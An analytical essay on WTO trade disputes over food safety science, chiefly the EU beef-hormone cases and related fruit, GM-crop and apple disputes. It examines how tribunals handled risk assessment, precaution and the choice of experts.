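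The panel questioned five scientists in February 1997. It had invited each side to nominate one, chosen two more from a list, and added a cancer specialist at the EU's request, according to the WTO panel report. The EU later objected to two of the five, one for links to the drug industry and the other for helping write JECFA's report on the same hormones. The second objection seems reasonable, since the panel was relying on this expert to help judge his own committee's work. The Appellate Body dismissed both objections because the EU had agreed to the selection procedure.

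The scientist who helped the EU most was an American government toxicologist, George Lucier. JECFA's method assumes that a small enough dose has no effect. Lucier accepted this for some substances that the body does not normally contain, but not for oestrogen. A woman's own oestrogen already contributes to her risk of breast cancer, so if a safe threshold exists, she has passed it. Suppose she has 100,000 molecules of oestradiol in circulation and a steak adds one more. The new molecule acts in the same way as the others, so her risk should rise by a tiny amount.

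Lucier also said that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe will get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases, he said, relate to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, plants and ordinary meat. He attributed one case to the oestrogen that farmers give cattle to promote growth, assuming they use it as prescribed.

Researchers could not confirm that one case by counting patients. Even if they followed a million women for life, chance alone would typically move the number of cases by about 300 in either direction. An estimate like Lucier's has to be calculated from the dose in the meat and the strength of the hormone.

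Len Ritter, a Canadian toxicologist, agreed that oestrogens cause cancer in humans but thought the residues from growth promotion posed no significant risk. He put a meaningful risk "somewhere in the range of one in a million", which was almost exactly Lucier's estimate. The two men therefore disagreed partly about whether a risk of that size should worry anyone, which toxicology cannot settle.

Jock McLean, an Australian scientist, pointed out that all meat contains oestrogen and that the amount added by an implant is too small to distinguish from the normal variation between animals. He said butter and cheese contain much more oestrogen by weight than treated meat. François André, from a French hormone laboratory, countered this argument by saying that cattle may break down injected hormones differently from their own, leaving different residues. Lucier and McLean doubted that the difference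 mattered for health. When the chairman asked whether scientists held two views on the point, Ritter said there were probably 30.

The panel then misread Lucier's estimate as covering all the oestrogen in treated meat, when he meant only the part that farmers add. The Appellate Body corrected this and calculated that, if Lucier was right, up to 371 of the EU's 371 million people could get cancer from the added hormones. Lucier's figure was for women, however, so about half that number would be closer.

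### Whether a rule must match the Codex standard

The SPS Agreement does not define when a measure is "based on" a Codex standard, so the panel had to decide how close the two must be.

The EU first argued that the standards did not apply, because Codex had set limits on residues but had not addressed whether farmers should use hormones. It also pointed to the narrow vote, and said that governments had debated the standards for years without knowing that the new treaty would make them matter in court. The panel answered that, under the treaty, it had to consider only whether a standard existed, not how many governments had voted for it.

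The panel held that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it gives the same level of protection as the standard. Codex allowed some residue from growth promotion for all five hormones, and the EU allowed none, so the ban failed this test.

The Appellate Body rejected the panel's premise that "based on" means the same as "conform to". It reasoned that, in ordinary English, one thing can be based on another without matching it. The negotiators had also used the two phrases in different paragraphs of the same article, and the Appellate Body presumed that they had done so on purpose. Finally, it considered the treaty's purpose, noting that the governments had described harmonization as a goal for the future. Requiring every measure to match Codex at once would have turned recommendations into binding law, and the Appellate Body would not assume that sovereign states had agreed to that without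 much clearer wording.

According to the WTO appeal report, a government therefore has three options:

- It can copy the Codex standard completely, and a tribunal will then presume that its measure is lawful.
- It can adopt some elements of the standard and not others. It gets no presumption, but it suffers no penalty either.
- It can aim for more protection than Codex offers and write a different rule, provided it meets the treaty's other conditions.

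The panel had treated the third option as an exception to a general duty to follow Codex. The Appellate Body called that option an "autonomous right", and so reversed the finding that the EU had broken the duty to base its measures on international standards.

The EU still had to produce scientific evidence. It argued that a government with "a scientific justification" for exceeding Codex needs no risk assessment, because the treaty mentions the two separately and joins them with "or". The Appellate Body conceded that the treaty article was badly drafted and that its own reading left the distinction with little effect. But the article ends by requiring every stricter measure to comply with the rest of the treaty, which requires a risk assessment.

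### The burden of proof

The panel had also held that a government which departs from Codex must prove that its measure is justified. The panel's main argument was that, because there is a presumption in favour of measures that conform to Codex, the burden of proof must fall on governments whose measures do not.

The Appellate Body rightly rejected the inference that, because food safety measures conforming to Codex standards are presumed to comply with the treaty, other measures must be presumed to violate it. A court might presume that a car with a current inspection certificate is safe without presuming that every car lacking one is dangerous. The presumption may encourage governments to adopt Codex standards, but placing a special burden of proof on those that do not would penalize them for a choice the treaty allows.

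The Appellate Body therefore applied the ordinary rule. The complaining government must first make a *prima facie* case, one strong enough that the panel has to rule in its favour if the other side fails to answer it. The defending government has to respond only after that. Here the United States and Canada had to show that the ban was not based on a risk assessment before the EU had to show that it was.

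The correction did not change the outcome of this dispute. The panel had never asked the United States and Canada for a *prima facie* case, but the Appellate Body reviewed the record and found, in a footnote, that they had made one. Making that case was not very hard, since the studies the EU relied on mostly found the hormones safe. The rule would matter more where the evidence was evenly divided and neither side could prove much.

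The evidence on MGA shows a weakness in this arrangement. The United States and Canada said they had assessed the hormone, and American regulators had approved it, but both governments refused to submit their studies because they were confidential. The EU asked the panel to demand the studies, and the panel declined. Lucier told the panel that MGA was about 30 times as potent as progesterone, the natural hormone it imitates. The panel had almost no other evidence about MGA. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had no duty to collect any, and that the EU had no risk assessment for the hormone.

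The EU could fairly complain that it lost over MGA, a substance whose safety data the other side held and would not share, although the EU could have commissioned its own research. The panel could have asked for the data, since the WTO's procedures include protections for confidential information.

### How far a tribunal may second-guess a government

A panel of trade specialists reviewing a government's scientific findings can examine the evidence afresh and substitute its own view, which lawyers call *de novo* review. Or it can defer to the government and check only that the government followed a proper procedure.

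The EU asked for deference, relying on a rule from the WTO's treaty on anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad at unfairly low prices. Under that rule, if national authorities have established the facts properly and evaluated them without bias, a panel must accept their conclusion even if it would have reached a different one. The EU said the same rule should apply to any highly complex factual question, including the health risks of hormones.

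The Appellate Body refused to apply the rule because it appears only in the anti-dumping treaty. When governments concluded that treaty, they agreed to consider after three years whether the rule could apply more generally, so they evidently did not think it already did. The Appellate Body also thought it had no authority to apply the rule to the SPS Agreement. How closely tribunals examine national decisions affects how much power governments have given the WTO, and governments had settled that balance when they negotiated the agreement.

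The WTO's Appellate Body took its standard of review from the organization's general rules on disputes, which tell every panel to make an "objective assessment of the facts". It said panels should not review the evidence from the beginning, because they are poorly equipped to redo a scientific investigation. But they also should not accept whatever a government tells them, because that would not be an assessment.

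This answer ruled out the two extremes without telling a panel what to do when it finds a government's reading of the evidence possible but unconvincing. The EU's proposed rule would at least have made clear that the government wins in that case.

The Appellate Body was clearer about when a panel breaks the rule. A panel does so only if it deliberately disregards or distorts the evidence, or makes an error so bad that it calls the panel's good faith into question. Misreading Lucier did not meet that standard, and neither did mistakenly misrepresenting what the panel's experts had said about the potential for hormone misuse under a ban compared with regulation. Panels therefore got a generous margin for honest scientific error, similar to the one the EU had unsuccessfully sought for governments.

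### Precaution

The EU described its ban as precautionary. It said the precautionary principle had become customary international law, or was at least a general principle of law. A customary rule binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law. In the EU's view, the principle allowed a government to be cautious both when assessing a risk and when deciding how to respond, without waiting for scientists everywhere to agree that the risk exists.

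The EU told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7, the treaty's provision for provisional measures, probably because it wanted to keep the ban permanently. It therefore had to rely on precaution as a general principle, outside the one article written for that purpose.

The United States denied that a precautionary principle existed in law and spoke instead of a precautionary "approach". It argued that a principle cannot create a risk assessment where there is none. Canada called precaution an emerging principle that might become law in future.

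The Appellate Body declined to settle this. It thought a ruling on such an abstract question was unnecessary, and probably imprudent, when scholars disagreed. It also noted that only months earlier the International Court of Justice had decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube without recognizing the principle as a new norm of environmental law.

The Appellate Body found the precautionary principle reflected in Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement and in each government's right to choose more protection than Codex offers. It also said that panels judging whether evidence is sufficient should remember that responsible governments commonly act cautiously where people might die. But the negotiators had not made precaution a defence for breaking the treaty's other rules. The EU could respond to an assessed risk as cautiously as it liked, but precaution did not override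 its duty to base measures on a risk assessment.

### Why the EU still lost

The Appellate Body made that duty easier to meet than the panel had. The panel wanted the EU to show an "identifiable risk", and at one point it seemed to dismiss Lucier's estimate because the risk was so small. The Appellate Body replied that the treaty sets no minimum size of risk. The treaty refers to the "potential" for harm, which means that harm is possible, and the Appellate Body found that the panel had wrongly equated this with "probability". A purely theoretical doubt would still not be enough, because science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone.

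The panel had also required evidence that European officials took a risk assessment into account when they adopted the ban or later. The Appellate Body found no basis for this requirement in the treaty. An assessment must reasonably support the measure, but a government can rely on one by another country or an international organization. This helped governments with old rules, which still needed a supporting assessment because the Appellate Body had rejected the EU's argument that rules adopted before 1995 were exempt.

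The Appellate Body gave governments similar latitude when scientists disagreed. A risk assessment may set out a minority view alongside the majority's, and a government may in good faith act on a view that most scientists reject if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". Acting on such a view does not by itself mean that the measure lacks a scientific basis, particularly if the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.

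The EU had several scientists on its side, but according to the WTO appeal report, it lost because the IARC reviews and the scientists' articles and opinions did not examine the residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to fatten cattle. The reviews showed only that the hormones can cause cancer in general. The studies that did examine the residues found them safe.

Lucier's estimate concerned residues in meat from treated cattle, which made it harder to dismiss. The Appellate Body objected that he had not based it on research he had done or supervised on those residues, and that one opinion at a hearing could not outweigh several studies. Its position is defensible, because Lucier gave the panel his result and general reasoning but no worked calculation that others could check. But the Appellate Body objected to the form of the evidence as much as to its content. The EU would have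 had a much stronger case if it had published an assessment showing how a given level of residues leads to one extra cancer per million women.

The EU's other possible defense was the risk that farmers would misuse the hormones. JECFA and the others had found them safe only under good veterinary practice, so their findings did not cover a rancher who gave too large a dose or slaughtered an animal too soon. The panel had refused to count this risk, saying that the chance of people breaking rules was a matter for risk management, not science.

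The Appellate Body disagreed, pointing out that the term "risk management" appears nowhere in the SPS Agreement, so the panel could not use it to narrow what a risk assessment may cover. A government may consider dangers in the world "where people live and work and die" as well as those a laboratory can measure. Food regulators still separate assessment from management in their own work, but after this ruling a WTO panel could not exclude a risk from an assessment simply because it arises from human behaviour.

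The EU had won the argument that a risk assessment could consider the misuse of hormones, but it had almost no evidence to put in one. The European Parliament's inquiry had looked at misuse for its 1989 Pimenta Report, but the EU did not give the panel the original studies and testimony. One paper at the EU's 1995 scientific conference discussed misuse and control systematically, but it offered a theoretical framework and did not investigate what was happening on American or Canadian farms or at European borders. The Appellate Body called the paper, at best, the beginning of an assessment.

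The EU's most avoidable failure was probably that it never estimated how often hormones were misused and how much harm this might do. Researchers cannot detect one extra cancer in 110,000, but they can test meat for excessive residues and visit feedlots to see how workers place implants. The EU claimed to have evidence that some American and Canadian meat had exceeded residue limits, but never used it to make such an estimate.

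### Whether the ban was protectionism

The panel's third finding, that the EU had broken Article 5.5's rule against arbitrary differences in caution, damaged the EU's reputation the most.

In one of its comparisons, the panel compared hormones that farmers add with those already in food. The EU allowed no residue of added hormones but set no limit on naturally occurring ones, although eggs and broccoli can contain more hormone than an implant adds to beef. The Appellate Body thought the comparison absurd, because consistency in the panel's sense would have required the EU to restrict ordinary eggs, milk and vegetables.

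It also accepted that the EU could let vets use the natural hormones as medicine while banning them for growth. Vets treated individual sick animals, or a breeding herd about once a year, and kept records, whereas growth promotion meant dosing whole herds for much of their lives.

The EU had more trouble explaining carbadox, a drug that European farmers could mix into feed to make piglets grow. The panel's experts confirmed that carbadox damages genes, and JECFA had described it as a carcinogen. The EU defended allowing it by arguing that carbadox was not a hormone, helped to prevent disease, was sold only in prepared feed, and left almost no residue in pork. The experts replied that a safer alternative existed and that some residue always remains. McLean added that Australia had banned carbadox to protect the workers who handle it. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the EU could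 not justify treating carbadox so much more leniently than the hormones.

The panel inferred from this that the ban protected European farmers. The EU wanted to get rid of surplus beef, whereas its pig farmers had no surplus and needed to compete abroad. Before the ban, fewer cattle had received hormones in Europe than in North America, so the ban hurt foreign farmers more.

The Appellate Body reversed this finding. It said that an unjustified difference is a warning sign, but that a complainant must also show that the measure results in discrimination or disguised protectionism. The EU's records showed years of public anxiety about cancer, scandals over smuggled drugs, and a need to replace conflicting national rules with a single rule for the common market. European beef producers also had to stop using the hormones, and nobody had suggested that they had lobbied for the import ban.

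The reversal cleared the EU of bad faith but did not make its ban lawful. It also separated inconsistency from protectionism, which the panel had treated as one question. The EU had been inconsistent over carbadox, but that did not make it protectionist. Nor does a government's sincere worry about a risk show that it has assessed that risk.

### Freedom to regulate

The European Commission welcomed the ruling the day it came out, emphasizing that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions and recognized a sovereign right to choose more protection than international standards provide. The EU had lost the case, but these points mattered. If the panel's reasoning had stood, any government stricter than Codex would have started each case at a disadvantage, and a narrow vote at Codex would have come close to making law for the whole WTO. Norway, a third party in the case,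 had argued that one country may want almost no deaths from a substance while another accepts one death per million people a year, and that the WTO should not choose between them. The Appellate Body's ruling was consistent with that argument.

The Commission exaggerated one point when it said the Appellate Body had agreed that assessing a health risk is not a quantitative analysis by laboratory methods. The Appellate Body had said only that governments may also consider matters that such methods cannot measure.

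A right to choose zero risk is of little use to a government that cannot get the evidence needed to exercise it. The EU wanted no added hormones in its beef, and its parliament and member governments had repeatedly supported the ban. The Appellate Body treated the public's fears as proof that the EU was sincere, but not as a substitute for the missing risk assessment. A poorer country would have found it even harder to commission the necessary studies. It could have relied on someone else's assessment, but only if that assessment had found a risk, and JECFA's had not.

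The ruling also put governments that act early at a disadvantage. Studies of a specific use of a specific substance tend to come late, often after the product is on the market, and the manufacturer may own the data. Article 5.7 was supposed to address this problem, but the EU had not invoked it, so the Appellate Body did not have to decide how much freedom it gives governments. A government that had assessed the risk was in a better position. Nothing in the ruling would have stopped the EU from banning hormones over a one-in-a-million risk if a proper assessment had found one.

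The EU set out to produce that assessment while keeping the ban, and its scientific committee reported in 1999. The deadline for complying passed in May that year, and in July the WTO authorized the United States and Canada to retaliate by raising tariffs on EU goods until the EU complied. The limits were US$116.8 million of trade a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada.

These sums were the value of European trade that the higher tariffs could cover, not fines, and American ranchers received none of the money. They were small for an economy of 371 million people, at about 31 US cents and 3 Canadian cents per person each year. The EU could afford to keep its ban on those terms, and it kept it after a further WTO ruling in 2008 and an eventual settlement over beef quotas. The tariffs mainly hurt European exporters whose products were on the American and Canadian lists, most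 of whom had no connection to the cattle industry.

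## How trade tribunals handled scientific uncertainty, 1999 to 2010

The EU lost the first hormone case without invoking Article 5.7, the SPS Agreement's provision for provisional measures, so the 1998 ruling left open how far a government may act before there is enough scientific evidence. Tribunals answered most of that question in five later disputes: three over fruit, one over genetically modified (GM) crops, and one over the same hormones.

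### Four conditions for a provisional measure

Japan has no codling moths, whose caterpillars bore into fruit, and it banned eight kinds of fruit and nuts from the United States and other countries where the moth lives. An exporting country could get the ban lifted by showing that fumigation killed the insect, but Japan wanted a separate trial for every variety. Proof that the treatment worked on one kind of apple did not count for another.

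The United States complained to the WTO in 1997, and the panel found very little evidence that a fruit's variety affects whether fumigation works. According to the WTO, one of the panel's scientific advisers, Dr Ducom, said that a few experiments had shown differences between varieties, but the treatment had proved effective enough in every confirmatory test. In 1999 the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan's rule for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts had no rational relationship to the evidence.

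Japan's fallback was Article 5.7. The Appellate Body read the article as setting four separate conditions: the evidence must be insufficient, the measure must be based on the available information, the government must seek the missing information, and it must review the measure within a reasonable time. A government that fails any one of these loses the article's protection, so the panel had not needed to decide whether the evidence on varieties was insufficient. It instead examined what Japan had done since adopting the rule. Japan had collected some information, but none of it addressed whether differences between varieties change how well fumigation works.

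Japan had also taken too long to review the rule, although the duty to review it had existed only since the treaty took effect in January 1995. The Appellate Body set no general deadline. A reasonable time for review depends partly on how hard the missing information is to get, and the panel had found that Japan could get it fairly easily. A government waiting for evidence about a cancer that takes decades to develop would presumably have longer.

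Ducom criticized the Americans almost as strongly. They wanted Japan to accept one treatment for all varieties of a fruit, including varieties that nobody had bred yet. He called this extrapolation a kind of intuition, no more scientific than Japan's position, and regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to test it. The panel was not convinced that the American alternative would protect Japan well enough. Neither government could prove its case about untested varieties, but Japan was restricting trade, and Article 5.7 made it responsible for gathering the missing evidence.

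### Missing evidence and remaining doubt

Japan's second apple case concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Since 1994 Japan had required American orchards exporting to it to have a 500-metre buffer zone and undergo regular tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Taken to Task on Apple Restrictions*. This time there was plenty of scientific evidence, because researchers had studied fire blight for about two centuries. The panel found only a negligible risk that ripe, healthy-looking apples would spread it.

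Japan argued that some uncertainty remained and that Article 5.7 covered it. The Appellate Body rejected this in November 2003, holding that evidence is insufficient only if it "does not allow, in quantitative or qualitative terms", an adequate risk assessment. A government that can do the assessment but is still unsure of the answer has to follow the treaty's ordinary rules.

Suppose one country has a hundred studies of an old pesticide, which put the lifetime risk of cancer between zero and three cases per million people. The risk is uncertain, but the country can still ban the pesticide, even permanently, because it has an assessment that shows a possible risk. Another country is considering a new pesticide that nobody has tested on animals, so it may not be able to assess the risk at all. If it has some information pointing to a danger, such as harm from a closely related chemical, it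 can impose a provisional ban, but it must then do research and revisit the question.

Politicians may find this distinction frustrating. Amador Hasbun (2009), in *The Precautionary Principle in the SPS Agreement*, observes that scientists accept uncertainty as an intrinsic part of their work, while for politicians it is a problem because the public demands protection before the scientists have an answer. The Appellate Body's reading is still better, because some doubt remains about every product, and if doubt were enough, governments could use Article 5.7 against anything.

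The Appellate Body also required risk assessments to be specific. It said that an abstract "risk of cancer" has no significance under the treaty, whereas the risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes does. Japan had to assess the chance that apple fruit in particular would bring in fire blight, not just the ways the disease might arrive in general. Japan also had to consider measures it might apply besides those it already had.

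### Genetically modified crops

In June 1999, five EU governments said they would block new approvals of GM crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Approvals stopped, although no law suspended them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, in the case known as *EC–Biotech*, and a panel there reported in 2006.

The panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that there was undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The EU argued that it was prudent to wait while the science developed. The panel replied that a regulator with little evidence can still refuse an application, approve it with conditions, or impose a provisional ban and review it later, but that under the treaty it cannot simply put off deciding. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops are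 safe.

The panel also examined nine bans by six national governments (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) on GM products that the EU had already approved. The EU defended the bans as provisional measures under Article 5.7. But its own scientific committees had assessed the products before approval and found no reason to think them dangerous, and they did not change that conclusion after considering the governments' objections.

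The panel rejected the precautionary defence because of these favourable assessments. It reasoned that the evidence was sufficient for a risk assessment because the committees had already assessed the risks, and that Article 5.7 therefore did not apply. The governments then needed a risk assessment that supported their bans, but the assessments they had were evidence against them.

The panel did not let a government's caution affect this conclusion. In a passage quoted in *United States* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body's report on the second hormone case, the panel accepted that a legislature's goals may influence which risks it studies and what it does about them. But the panel saw no apparent link between those goals and assessing how large a risk is.

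This reasoning goes too far. A completed assessment shows that the scientists who wrote it thought they had enough evidence, but other competent scientists may disagree. The reasoning also discourages governments from assessing risks, because a country whose scientists had never studied a crop would have been in a better position to ban it than one whose scientists had studied it and found nothing. The EU did not appeal, so the Appellate Body did not consider the argument until the hormone dispute came back.

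### The EU's second attempt on hormones

After losing in 1998, the EU paid for 17 studies of the six hormones. Its scientific committee reviewed them, along with other research, in opinions published in 1999, 2000 and 2002. The committee concluded that oestradiol is a "complete carcinogen", meaning it can start tumours as well as help them grow. If so, JECFA's argument that a small enough dose is harmless does not hold.

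The EU also collected the evidence on misuse that it had lacked in the first case. Researchers simulated careless use by putting implants in the wrong place and giving the wrong doses. Levels of oestradiol and its breakdown products in the meat then ranged from twice to several hundred times those in untreated animals. The EU also sent inspectors to the United States and Canada to examine their controls on the hormones.

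The committee thought there was too little information to complete an assessment of any of the other five hormones. It found no new data on testosterone or progesterone in beef, and zeranol, trenbolone and MGA had only weak effects in tests for genetic damage.

The EU's new directive of September 2003 followed this division. It permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol, based on the committee's risk assessment, and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones, under Article 5.7. American beef from cattle treated with any of the six still could not be sold in Europe, but the EU said it had now complied with the 1998 ruling and that the United States and Canada should drop their retaliatory tariffs. They refused, and in November 2004 the EU brought its own WTO complaint against them.

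As the United States pointed out, the EU had argued in the first case that the evidence on the five hormones was sufficient for a risk assessment, and now argued that the same evidence was insufficient. This was awkward but not necessarily contradictory, because new research can expose gaps in old research. The United States and Canada both accepted that this could happen but denied that it had happened here.

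In March 2008 the panel found against both bans. It held that the EU had not properly assessed the risk from oestradiol in treated meat, and that there was sufficient evidence on the other five hormones to assess their risks. The Appellate Body reversed both findings that October.

### Two experts from JECFA

The panel had consulted six scientists, and the EU objected repeatedly to two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Boisseau had served on JECFA from 1987 to 2002 and had helped evaluate all six hormones. He chaired the 1999 session that set acceptable daily intakes for the three natural ones. Boobis had worked on four of the hormones and was one of the officials responsible for writing up that session.

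The panel thought this experience made the two men more useful, since JECFA's assessments were central to the case. It also argued that JECFA's reports were not their own work, because JECFA decides by consensus, and that scientists are used to reviewing studies that contradict theirs. The EU answered that a scientific journal does not ask a person to review a paper that attacks his own theory.

A journal editor can judge whether a hostile review is fair, but the panel admitted that it was "not in a position to evaluate the scientific data" itself, which is why it had asked for help. It relied heavily on what it heard from Boisseau and Boobis, who answered most of its questions.

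The Appellate Body found that the panel had violated the EU's right to a fair hearing by asking two people who helped produce JECFA's assessments to evaluate an EU assessment that explicitly rejected them. It did not object to the two having strong views, which it expected of experts. Boisseau's answer on progesterone shows the conflict. He quoted JECFA's conclusion that the hormone does not damage genes, then the EU committee's admission that it could not quantify the risk, and concluded that the evidence did not support the EU.

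A similar objection had failed in the first hormone case because the EU had accepted the selection procedure, but this time the EU objected throughout. Past work for the United Nations' expert committee turned out to be a bigger problem than past work for industry. The EU's complaint that Boobis received money from a drug company failed because the EU had not shown any link between that company and makers of veterinary drugs or the hormones.

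### Coherent reasoning from respectable science

The Appellate Body also explained much more clearly than in 1998 how a panel should review a government's risk assessment. The panel should decide whether the assessment is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether it is correct.

According to the WTO, a panel has to identify the science that the government relied on and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It can be a minority view, but it must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field. The panel then checks whether the government's conclusions follow from that evidence and whether those conclusions justify the restriction. It can consult experts on each of these steps, but it should not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

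The hormone panel had worked in the wrong order. It summarized its six experts' opinions on oestradiol and decided which were best before turning to the EU's assessment. It also reported that three of the experts saw no appreciable risk of cancer from residues in treated meat. The Appellate Body said that deciding whether the residues posed such a risk was not the job of the panel or its experts.

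The panel had quoted statements by two of the scientists that helped the EU, without explaining why those statements did not matter. Vincent Cogliano said that the EU assumed oestradiol has no safe threshold, while the United States and Canada assumed that it has one and that residues in meat fall below it. Neither side had demonstrated its view. Joseph Guttenplan thought the EU had identified possible harms thoroughly, but that the evidence on whether they would occur was weak.

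Guttenplan's answer counts against the EU under the panel's approach, but it might be enough under the Appellate Body's, which only required the EU to show that residues in treated meat could contribute to harm. The EU did not have to estimate the size of the risk, separate the residues' effect from that of other sources of oestrogen, or test the meat on people, which the Appellate Body said would be unethical if the substance might be toxic. But as in 1998, the EU still had to connect the danger to the meat.

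The panel again refused to consider the evidence on misuse, and the Appellate Body again ruled that this was a mistake. Guttenplan said the potential for harm might be significant if farmers did not follow good veterinary practice.

The Appellate Body again rejected the EU's proposed standard, which would have required only a "reasonable scientific basis" for a measure. But a government supported by a respectable minority of scientists now had a much better chance of winning than under the panel's approach.

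### How much new evidence reopens a settled assessment

JECFA had assessed all five of the provisionally banned hormones, and Codex had standards for four of them. The panel inferred from this that the evidence had once been sufficient, so the EU had to show that it no longer was. To do so, the EU needed a "critical mass" of new evidence that called into question the "fundamental precepts" of existing knowledge.

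The Appellate Body thought this came close to requiring a scientific revolution. It described scientific change as a spectrum from small advances to a complete change of outlook. Small advances are not enough to reopen an assessment, and neither is the possibility of more research, which always exists. But new evidence from a qualified and respected source is enough if it casts doubt on whether scientists can still assess the risk objectively from the existing evidence. JECFA's assessments are evidence that the science is sufficient, but they are not conclusive.

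In 1994, Klein and colleagues developed a test for oestradiol about a hundred times more sensitive than the usual one, and found much lower levels in children before puberty than earlier tests had. This mattered because hormones in beef would then add proportionally more to a child's own supply than scientists had thought. Suppose scientists believe a child's body makes 100 units of oestrogen a day, so a portion of beef that adds one unit raises the total by 1 percent. If the child really makes only ten units, the same portion raises it by 10 percent.

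The panel dismissed the study because it concerned only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones, and because nobody had properly validated the new test. These doubts were reasonable, but Boobis, who shared the one about validation, accepted that oestradiol levels in boys were probably lower than scientists had thought, though not as low as Klein's figures. Wolfgang Sippell, another of the panel's experts, called the new methods a "quantum leap" and thought the available data were insufficient. The EU committee had also relied on uncertainty about children's natural hormone levels when it declined to set a threshold for any of the six hormones. The Appellate Body said the panel should have looked into whether the study mattered for the other five.

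The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's view, which drew on *EC–Biotech*, that a government's chosen level of protection has nothing to do with whether the evidence is sufficient. A government that wants more protection than Codex offers may need to study things that JECFA did not. For example, a country that accepts a certain residue in the average adult's diet but none that could affect a small child needs data on small children. The United States and Canada conceded at the hearing that a stricter goal could affect the scope and methods of an assessment. The Appellate Body added that the goal must not determine the assessment's result.

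The 2008 ruling makes the argument against the national GM bans look weaker, because a panel following it would have had to ask whether the governments had a respectable reason to think the EU's own committees had missed something. An assessment by those committees would still have been good evidence that the science was sufficient, and the bans might well have failed anyway.

The ruling also blurred the line the Appellate Body had drawn in the fire blight case. A respected minority of scientists can now support a permanent measure, by providing the basis for a risk assessment, or a provisional one, by showing that no objective assessment is possible. A government with a few dissenting scientists may be able to choose between the two. A provisional measure commits the government to research, and the Appellate Body said the government should be able to name the gaps in the evidence and the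 steps it will take to fill them. The government does not have to promise results, and in an emergency tribunals will take the urgency into account when judging its efforts.

### Why the dispute had no answer

The Appellate Body rejected the panel's reasoning on both bans, but did not find either ban lawful. It normally completes a panel's analysis only when the panel has established enough facts or the two sides agree on them. Here the facts were heavily disputed, and much of the expert evidence came from two people the panel should not have consulted. The Appellate Body could not send the case back to the panel, so it made no finding on whether the new directive complied with the treaty.

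The 1998 ruling therefore stayed in force. The EU had not proved that it had complied, so the United States and Canada could keep their tariffs. The Appellate Body recommended that the parties start another case to settle the matter. Cho (2009), in *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*, records that the United States circulated a written statement of its concerns on 12 November 2008, two days before WTO members adopted the report.

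The EU had spent years producing the risk assessment it was told it needed, but a decade after the first ruling no tribunal had validly decided whether that assessment was good enough. Tribunals had also not decided whether the EU had done enough research on the other five hormones or reviewed its provisional ban in time, because the panel had stopped once it found that the evidence was sufficient.

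### Expert judgement and New Zealand apples

Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples since 1921 because of fire blight, a bacterial disease. In 2006 it agreed to admit them under strict conditions based on a long official risk analysis. A team of experts had divided the path to an outbreak into steps, such as an infected apple being picked, the bacteria surviving storage, and the bacteria reaching an Australian tree. They estimated the probability of each step and combined the estimates in a computer model. Where they had no data, they used their own judgement.

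New Zealand complained that these judgements exaggerated the risk, and the panel agreed. One problem was how the team modelled events it considered negligible. It gave them a probability between zero and one in a million, with every value in that range equally likely, so the average was one in two million. If Australia imported 100 million apples a year and such an event could happen separately to each apple, that average would imply 50 events a year. If the real probability were one in a billion, there would be about one event every ten years.

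On appeal, Australia argued that the panel had mishandled the expert testimony and misunderstood the risk analysis, as the WTO's *Australia* (2010) records. It also argued that a panel should accept an expert's judgement on each step if it falls within the range that scientists consider legitimate. The Appellate Body replied that this test applies to the science a government relies on, and that the government's reasoning from that science must also be objective and coherent, including at the intermediate steps. Experts may use their judgement where data are missing, but they must explain how they reached it.

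When WTO members adopted the reports on 17 December 2010, New Zealand welcomed the finding that all 16 of the Australian measures at issue broke the rules on risk assessment and scientific evidence, according to the University of Reading (2010). But the Appellate Body reversed a separate finding that Australia could have protected itself against fire blight with a milder rule, such as admitting only ripe apples without symptoms. The panel had relied too heavily on the flaws in Australia's analysis, and those flaws did not show that the risk was low.

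### Can judges review science?

Lang (2008) counts these cases among the most closely watched and carefully critiqued in WTO law. Many of the objections arise because trade judges are not scientists. Cho argues that judges should not review the substance of risk science at all and should check only whether governments have met their procedural obligations.

The 2008 standard goes part of the way towards judging risk assessments by their procedure alone, but the Australian case shows why going further would be a mistake. Australia's procedure looked excellent, with a team of experts, a formal model and a long published report. Someone had to read the reasoning to notice that an event rated "negligible" could happen 50 times a year. The panel could check this with some arithmetic and outside advice, without becoming an authority on fire blight.

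Critics also object that tribunals ask science to settle questions about values, and this objection is stronger. If Cogliano was right, the argument over oestradiol depended on whether the hormone has a safe threshold, and neither side could prove its assumption. Which assumption people make depends on whether they worry more about missing a real danger or about banning harmless food. The 2008 panel treated the choice as a scientific question with a best answer. The Appellate Body's standard is better because it lets a government assume cautiously that there is no safe threshold if respectable scientists do too. But a government cannot defend a food safety measure by saying only that its citizens dislike the product.

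Choosing experts is a harder problem, because few people understand hormone residues in beef well enough to advise a tribunal, and JECFA recruits from the same small group. The choice of two of the six scientists was enough to undermine a panel report that had taken years to produce. The Appellate Body acknowledged that panels have trouble finding suitable experts, but did not say where to find them. A panel could still ask JECFA's members to explain JECFA's work and other people to review the government's.

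The best defence of the system is that disguised protectionism is widespread in food and farming. In *Evolving WTO Law Concerning Health, Safety and Environmental Measures*, Orellana (2009) calls agricultural trade one of the most protectionist fields in international economic law and is not surprised that governments agreed to strict tests. He also thinks the Appellate Body has become more sensitive to the aims of health measures. Amador Hasbun reports that many WTO members regard the precautionary principle as a phony invention that shields inefficient farmers.

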